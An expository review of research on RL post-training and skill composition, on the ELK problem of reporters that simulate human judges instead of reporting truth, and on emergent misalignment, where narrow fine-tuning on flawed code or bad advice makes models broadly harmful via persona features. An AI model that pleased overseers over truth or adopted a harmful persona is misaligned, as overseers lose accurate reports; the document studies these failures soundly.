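Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 25 functions that transform text. The functions had meaningless names, so the model could not guess what they did. If $f$ reverses a word and $g$ removes repeated neighbouring letters, then $g$ turns "balloon" into "balon", and $f(g(\text{"balloon"}))$ is "nolab".

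The model first learned each function separately. It then practised problems that nested two functions and was rewarded only for the right final answer. The test problems nested functions that had never appeared in the nested training problems.

| Training after learning the single functions | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
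| Fine-tuning on its own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Accuracy on four nested functions rose from 1% to about 15% after training. On five nested functions, the trained model's lead over its starting model grew from 4 percentage points when each had one attempt to about 25 points when each had 1,024. Yuan and colleagues see this growing lead as clear evidence of a new skill.

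But greater reliability on each step could also widen the gap. Suppose solving a problem takes five correct steps, and training raises the success rate on each step from 10% to 50%. A single attempt then succeeds about 3% of the time instead of once in 100,000. Given 1,024 attempts, the trained model almost always solves the problem at least once, while the starting model does so only about 1% of the time. In practice the trained model can solve a new problem, even though it has only improved at steps it could already do.

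The change in the model's mistakes is more convincing. Before the nested training, its most common failure on three-function problems was to ignore the nesting altogether. Afterwards this failure disappeared, and most remaining errors came from applying a single function wrongly.

The skill also transferred to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown improved from about 17% to 35% on three-number problems after reinforcement learning on text functions alone, while one that had not learned them failed completely.

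*OMEGA* (2025) seems to contradict these results. After reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills, models did well on each skill but mostly failed on problems that required two together. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training did not reward the models for combining skills. Their own model also failed to generalise when trained only on single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks, though training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

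Other controlled experiments support Yuan and colleagues. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a model from scratch on simple symbol-rewriting rules, so they knew everything in its data. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on Countdown could build expressions with structures absent from their training, although some structures remained difficult.

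### Do the parts have to come first?

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model must master each skill before it can learn to combine them. Its questions required one fact the model had memorised and another it had just read. For example, the prompt might name a magazine's new editor and ask for the occupation of the editor's business partner, whom the model knew about only from training. All the people were invented, so the 1.5-billion-parameter model could not have encountered them in pretraining.

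Fine-tuning a model on two skills separately gave it 24–35% accuracy on questions that required both, depending on how unfamiliar the questions were. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 of these combined questions then nearly doubled its accuracy. Models that had learned only one of the skills did not generalise well after the same reinforcement learning.

A model fine-tuned directly on questions that combined two skills reached 90% accuracy on familiar question types, but only 18% when a question involved a relation, such as "adviser", that no training question had covered. Reinforcement learning barely improved this model's accuracy, and the improvement over the starting model disappeared within 32 attempts. When the model had learned the two skills separately, the improvement from reinforcement learning persisted even at 512 attempts.

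In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found a case where knowing the parts was not enough for a model to learn a new method. They taught a small model to do arithmetic with relabelled digits, working either forwards from the start of a calculation or backwards from its result. When the model had learned both methods, reinforcement learning quickly taught it which one suited each problem, and its accuracy on long calculations rose from 47% to 96%. A model that had learned only the forward method barely improved, from 57% to 58%. No new method emerged in any of their experiments.

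They also tested problems that chained several smaller ones together. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, even though the model could already solve each part. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this finding is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

### When training never samples a complete solution

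*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation for much of this disagreement. The effect of reinforcement learning depends on whether the model can perform each part of a task and whether it ever produces a complete solution during training. These two conditions give three regimes.

In the amplification regime, the model has the component skills and can combine them, and training makes it succeed more often. In the composition-limited regime, it has the skills but rarely or never combines them, so it may need worked examples, easier problems or rewards for intermediate steps. In the acquisition-limited regime, it lacks some of the skills and usually has to learn them by other means.

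Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, so 41728 becomes 17284. G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry, so 41728 becomes 71728. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G, and the model earned a reward only if every step was right.

Three small models each received six kinds of preparation, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The table shows their single-attempt accuracy on 150 new problems before and after the reinforcement learning.

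| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

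After learning F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning did not help either Qwen model. When 100 combined examples were added to their preparation, both models solved a few problems, and reinforcement learning then increased the number they solved.

Gemma may not be a real exception, even though it improved from zero on the test problems without any combined examples. Qu found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning began, and these rare successes were apparently enough to start the improvement.

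The same condition fits the other experiments. The model Yuan and colleagues used could often solve two-function problems given many attempts, so reinforcement learning had successes to work with. What the model learned then carried over to longer problems that it had almost never solved. The worst-case barrier for rarely sampled answers does not account for this transfer. The model Cheng and colleagues used answered at least 24% of combined questions before reinforcement learning. The model that failed to learn chained arithmetic may have had too few successes to learn from.

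Qu's results also complicate the claim that a model must master every part first. After learning F and 300 combined examples, the models still failed almost every time to apply G alone, yet they used G successfully in some combined problems. Testing skills in isolation can therefore miss a skill that the model has only in context. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that testing the parts predicts anything more than counting complete solutions does. The experiments also used small models and a very simple task, so they support the three regimes more as a way to diagnose a failure than as a law about large systems.

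### New facts

Learning facts differs from learning skills because one fact seldom helps a model find another. A model that learns to nest two functions can nest others, but knowing one invented person's employer doesn't help it guess the next person's. If there are 10,000 equally likely employers, a model that guesses at random needs about 10,000 attempts to find the right one. Learning 10,000 such facts by trial and error would take about 100 million attempts, so it is much easier to put them in the training text.

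Early evidence suggested that fine-tuning was a poor way to add knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that a model learned examples with new facts more slowly than examples that matched its existing knowledge. As it learned the new facts, it made more errors about things it had known before.

Experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that fine-tuning can add many facts, but that the model may be able to use them only in familiar ways. They trained one model on invented biographies and roughly 88,000 questions about them. Another model learned to answer questions from facts in the prompt.

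| Where the facts were | Familiar types of question | New combinations of familiar relations | Questions with a relation never asked about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the weights, after fine-tuning | 94% | 82% | 4% |
| In the prompt | 99% | 96% | 70% |

The model could be trained on text that named someone's adviser and still almost never use that fact if no training question was about advisers. The fine-tuned model in the news experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues also did better when its prompt included the facts.

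Reinforcement learning improved how the model combined facts more than how it recalled them. Among the errors that Cheng and colleagues analysed, the share that were failures to recall a memorised fact rose from 14% before reinforcement learning to 70% afterwards. The model made fewer mistakes in reading the prompt and connecting the facts, so this share could rise without recall getting worse.

### What carries over to human preferences

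Most of these studies used automatically checked rewards, and none of the training runs described here used human comparisons. *KARL* comes closest because its biomedical reports could earn partial credit, but reference answers still determined which facts counted.

Learning from comparisons also depends on having good answers among those compared. If a model never combines two skills itself, a person or a stronger model could write an answer that does and add it to the comparisons.

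As in the 20-token example, people may notice partial success when a right-or-wrong checker gives GRPO nothing to learn from. In Qu's task, someone who could see the intermediate strings might prefer an answer with two correct steps to an answer with one. Such preferences could help a model leave the composition-limited regime.

However, if the person comparing answers can't recognise partial progress, she may choose based on style. GRPO can then amplify differences that hardly matter. If a reward model fitted to her choices scores two failed answers 0.51 and 0.49, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of 1 and −1, the same values that a right answer and a wrong one would get.

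The success with longer problems is less certain to carry over to preference feedback. Yuan and colleagues generated 50,000 two-function problems and sampled 16 attempts at each one they used, so a full pass through the problems would require 800,000 judgements. People cannot provide that many, so a reward model would have to make most of them. A program can check five nested functions as accurately as two, but a reward model fitted to judgements of short answers may be wrong about long ones. The language model might then learn to combine skills in ways that score well but that people don't want.

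Loss of variety probably carries over too, since it can happen whenever training concentrates on high-scoring answers. It could be especially harmful when people are still working out what they want. Each new batch of comparisons usually comes from the latest model, so a behaviour that became rare in an early round may never appear in a later one. A KL penalty may not prevent this. When Yue and colleagues added a small one, single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without it. Including some base-model answers in later comparisons would give people another chance to choose behaviours the trained model has stopped showing.

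## Representing a human goal and pursuing it

A program cannot reliably check whether an answer is honest, so developers who want an honest model depend on human judgement. Pretraining should help the model learn the concept of honesty, because people often write about it. But three claims about such a concept are easy to confuse. The first is that the concept is readable, meaning that researchers can decode it from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The second is that the model can act in ways that serve the concept. The third is that feedback has tied the model's behaviour to the concept rather than to something that usually accompanies it.

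Suppose a hospital wants accurate summaries of medical studies. Researchers find a pattern in a model's activations that separates accurate finished summaries from inaccurate ones, so accuracy is readable from the activations. The model may still be unable to write an accurate summary of a long study, because recognising a good summary is easier than writing one. A stronger model can write one when prompted to be careful. The hospital then trains this stronger model on the choices of doctors who have no time to read the studies. Accurate summaries tend to sound confident, so the doctors' choices fit "write confidently" as well as "write accurately". Training may then produce a model that writes confident summaries whether or not they are right, even though accuracy is still readable from its activations and it could still write accurate summaries.

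Readability is the easiest of the three to establish. Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, for example, describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. Researchers can test whether such a pattern affects behaviour by adding it to the activations, which is called steering, and checking how the answers change. But neither identifying a pattern nor steering with it shows which concept a round of feedback has trained the model to pursue.

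### Why light training might be enough

In his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth argues that ordinary training could produce an AI system that pursues human values, though he puts the chance at about 10%.

Wentworth's first premise is that models learn the concepts people use during pretraining. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict the forest perfectly without containing any simple representation of a tree. Real systems can't compute in such detail, so they need summaries. A tree's species and size have predictable effects on things far away, while the exact positions of its molecules have almost none. Wentworth calls a concept that keeps only the information relevant far away a natural abstraction, and expects many kinds of predictive system to learn the same ones. Neural networks trained only to predict often have a single neuron or direction that responds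 to trees. He thinks "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gives a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems will represent human values simply.

The second premise is that feedback can point to this representation. Any data about what people want is only a proxy for what they value, but if a model already represents human values simply, using that representation is an easy way to fit the data. The feedback must be good enough to show that values matter, yet too noisy for the model to work out exactly how people produced it. Wentworth warns that this window may not exist. He gives the second premise a 10–20% chance of holding if the first does, so the chance that both hold is 7–14%.

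If both premises hold, light training should be enough, because it only has to connect behaviour to a concept the model already has. This amounts to the superficial alignment hypothesis applied to goals instead of skills.

### Does pretraining learn the right concept?

Language models are a favourable case for the first premise because they learn from text that people wrote using human concepts. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) reviews evidence that training after pretraining mostly reuses existing representations. One study it cites found a direction that tracks how strongly a model behaves like an AI assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters.

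Human goals may be harder to specify for future systems. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a system that predicts the world using concepts with no clear human counterpart. The paper says large language models may already do some of their thinking this way.

A model that learns human concepts well will learn several that could fit the same feedback. These include what is true, what people believe and what they say to please each other, since representing each one helps the model predict what people write. A model can therefore represent the intended goal, but having also learned the competing concepts can make it harder to train the model to pursue that goal.

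### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth himself raised a major objection to the second premise. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. In one, a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but the pictures don't reveal it, so she ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. She would rank it low if a news photograph showed mass graves, so the AI may learn that she wants to keep genocides out of the news.

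Let $x$ be the full state of a world, $o$ the pictures she sees and $u(x)$ how much she values the world as it really is. Her choices can depend only on her estimate:

$$\hat u(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[u(x) \mid o\right]$$

She forms the expectation from her own beliefs about what lies behind the pictures, so two worlds that look the same get the same estimate, however different they are. The robot whose features left out noise could not represent a difference that its operator could hear. Here, the AI may represent the difference, but the person doesn't know about it.

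Wentworth considers asking a person to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures. This works only if she can predict what the actions will do, and some of them may involve things she has no concept of, just as a premodern thinker had no concept of genetic engineering. Her values may also refer to things that don't exist. If she cares about the happiness of ghosts, an AI that adopts her picture of the world will make bad predictions, while one that uses an accurate picture will find nothing in it that matches her goal.

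The objection matters less for goals that a judge can fully observe. She can estimate politeness well because tone is visible in the text, but accuracy, safety and honesty often depend on facts she cannot see.

### What is true and what the judge would approve

Christiano, Cotra and Xu pose this problem as a puzzle about training. Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people judge the predicted videos. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera still showed it in place. The AI must use information about the tampering to predict the video correctly, but people who see only the video would approve.

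The obvious solution is to train a second part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The reporter can read the predictor's internal state, and people train it on cases they understand. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. If people label every training case correctly, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If people make mistakes, the simulator has lower loss because it reproduces them.

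A small calculation shows when Wentworth's window could help. Suppose a judge answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and hidden tampering leads her to the wrong belief in 20 of them. She also slips at random, so she reports her belief only 90% of the time. If both reporters allow for these slips, the expected evidence for the simulator over the translator, measured as the logarithm of the odds, is

$$20 \times (0.9 - 0.1)\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 35$$

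That corresponds to odds of more than a quadrillion to one. If she reports her belief only 55% of the time, the figure falls to 0.4, or odds of about 1.5 to 1. Her answers still favour the translator over random guessing by about 100 to 1, so even a mild preference for simpler solutions could be enough to favour the translator overall. But 100,000 equally noisy questions with the same share of tampering would again favour the simulator overwhelmingly, so in this example the window exists but collecting more data closes it.

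### Stronger judges and simpler concepts

One reply is to use better-informed judges. A person could operate the vault herself, try to fool other people, and then label the results, since she knows what she did. Christiano, Cotra and Xu answer that the reporter could simulate a more careful person who checks for every trick a human might think of. The reporter would then pass this test but still miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands.

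AI assistants could extend what the judges understand. The authors grant that these assistants might be honest and effective, but argue that training a network to predict something may take much less computation than explaining it to people. Judges with a similar amount of computation could then understand less than the predictor. Still, judges can be made much better in practice. Giving a doctor time to read the study, or an assistant that points her to the relevant page, removes many of the errors that favour the simulator.

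Another reply is that a penalty on complexity might favour truthful answers. A translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, while a human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But the dictionary may grow as the predictor becomes more complicated, while the model of a person stays the same size, so beyond some point the simulator would be simpler.

They consider penalising computing time more promising, because the predictor has already worked out what happened and the translator can reuse the result. They could not rule out the possibility that some training set would give the translator a lasting speed advantage. A later proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses that state as a random seed to choose among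 the situations that fit the video.

These counterexamples show what could go wrong in the worst case, but they don't measure how often it does. The authors reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure, because they want one that still works on far more capable systems. The argument from simplicity also faces a difficulty in language models, because a base model has already learned to predict what people say, so a human simulator no longer has to build a model of a person from scratch. Given the pretrained weights, a short program may be enough to compute either "what is true" or "what a person would approve".

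### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on emergent misalignment give some evidence about which concepts light training picks up. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives their rates of harmful answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the same code was paired with requests for security course material.

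Marks and colleagues explain this by what each example implies about the speaker. On their account, a base model can simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If training worked like a Bayesian update, the weight of a character $c$ after a set of examples $D$ would be

$$P(c \mid D) \propto P(c)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, c)$$

where $x_i$ is a request and $y_i$ the answer. Suppose a malicious character starts with a millionth of the weight of a helpful one, and each piece of flawed code is twice as likely to come from the malicious character. Twenty examples then bring the two level. If the request asks for flawed code, a helpful character would write it too, and the examples don't change the balance.

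A character who is careless about security but otherwise decent would fit the code as well as a malicious one. Which one the model learns depends on how readily training reaches each. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites an argument by Soligo and colleagues that the broad change to a malicious character is easier for the optimiser to learn than the narrow change to a careless one.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, each active on relatively few texts. Of 2.1 million features, they tested the 1,000 that looked most promising after fine-tuning on bad advice or flawed code, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled harmful answers. The strongest, a "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally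 questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it made the original model give harmful answers, and subtracting it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models.

Their reinforcement learning experiment is closest to preference feedback. A grading model rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers, and o3-mini then behaved harmfully on unrelated questions in many of the domains tested. Since each reward carries little information, the researchers infer that general misbehaviour is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of the trained models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

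### Was the character there before?

Nadaf tested this by looking for the structure before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same text through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced the share of harmful answers to unrelated questions from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the original directions to the model without fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% harmful answers.

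This is good evidence that the fine-tuning used something already in the model, but the model had already been through instruction training, so the directions may not have come from pretraining. Removing them also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained on, so the intervention may have blocked much more than a change of character. In Nadaf's own runs on code, the security-course version led to at least as many harmful answers as the plain version.

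Other work links the characters to pretraining more directly. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features produced harmful answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used the pretrained model's activations to partly predict which questions would get harmful answers after fine-tuning. The most direct evidence is an experiment by Tice and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues cite. Adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made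 it behave better.

Whether fine-tuning selects one coherent character is less clear. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI.

| Training data | Says it is the misaligned AI | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries |
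| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad medical, financial or sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Flawed code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |

In a preliminary analysis, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-description were almost unrelated, so training could change one without the other. This is tentative evidence against a single villain persona, which would presumably describe itself consistently.

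Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's general ability to play characters. They had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the ends of the scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 73% after training on flawed code and 48% after training on sound code. Since training on sound code also raised the rate, some of the damage comes from fine-tuning in general.

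The size of the effect also varies widely. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase, the averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, although the low figure may be because the training method reached only part of that model. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the usual eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. This evidence supports a loose version of the selection account, in which narrow training strengthens a mixture of existing traits that depends on the model and the data.

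### Selecting a neighbour by accident

If a goal is close to a character the model already has, a little feedback may be enough to select it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and harmful answers fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, although the advice was unrelated to the original fault.

Such repairs may be less complete than they look. *Knowingly Wrong* describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which, after further harmless training, the problem no longer appeared on general tests but persisted on prompts that resembled the harmful data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a very quick recovery in its experiments came largely from differences in length between the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment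 and recovery.

Feedback can just as easily select an unwanted character that is similar to the intended one. The doctors in the hospital example want a careful colleague, but a smooth salesman would win many of the same comparisons. Both characters are common in pretraining text. If training moves the model towards the salesman, the model may also start to flatter patients or hide mistakes, even though no doctor rewarded that behaviour. This is a prediction from experiments with deliberately bad data, none of which used human comparisons.

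The comparisons that best prevent this are those where the two characters would act differently and the judge knows the facts, such as a hesitant, accurate summary against a confident, false one. Context can also help, as in the inoculation prompting that Marks and colleagues describe, where developers change the request to ask explicitly for the unwanted behaviour. A model trained on flawed code in this way does not become broadly misaligned, because writing flawed code when asked to does not suggest malice.

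Unwanted selection may also begin before ordinary tests detect it. When Wang and colleagues mixed flawed answers into correct data, the toxic persona feature became more active once 5% of the examples were flawed. Harmful answers began to appear only at a higher share, somewhere between 25% and 75%.

### Concepts that pretraining never formed

Some traits that are desirable in an AI rarely appear in human writing. Marks and colleagues mention being comfortable with shutdown or modification, coordinating with many copies of oneself, and having no lasting memory. Many AI characters in fiction also behave badly. Marks and colleagues therefore suggest writing stories about AI systems with these traits and adding the stories to the training data before the feedback stage.

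Tice and colleagues showed that such additions to the training data can change behaviour, but their experiment changed how often the data described familiar kinds of conduct, without adding a new concept. Yuan and colleagues came closer to adding one with their invented text functions, but the model learned these from examples, and the functions relied on familiar steps. In robotics, people have taught a learner a missing feature, but only by giving it richer input than comparisons.

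Nadaf's removal experiment hints at what happens when a model cannot use the relevant concept. The model did not learn to give the bad advice in another way during fine-tuning, and its score for giving it fell from 0.90 to zero. If this carries over to wanted goals, light training may fail when the concept it would normally use is missing. But Nadaf kept removing the directions on every pass, so the model could not rebuild them, and measured the advice on the same scale as general misbehaviour. None of these studies ran a direct test, in which researchers would filter a concept out of the pretraining text, check that the base model lacks it, and then try to teach it through comparisons alone.
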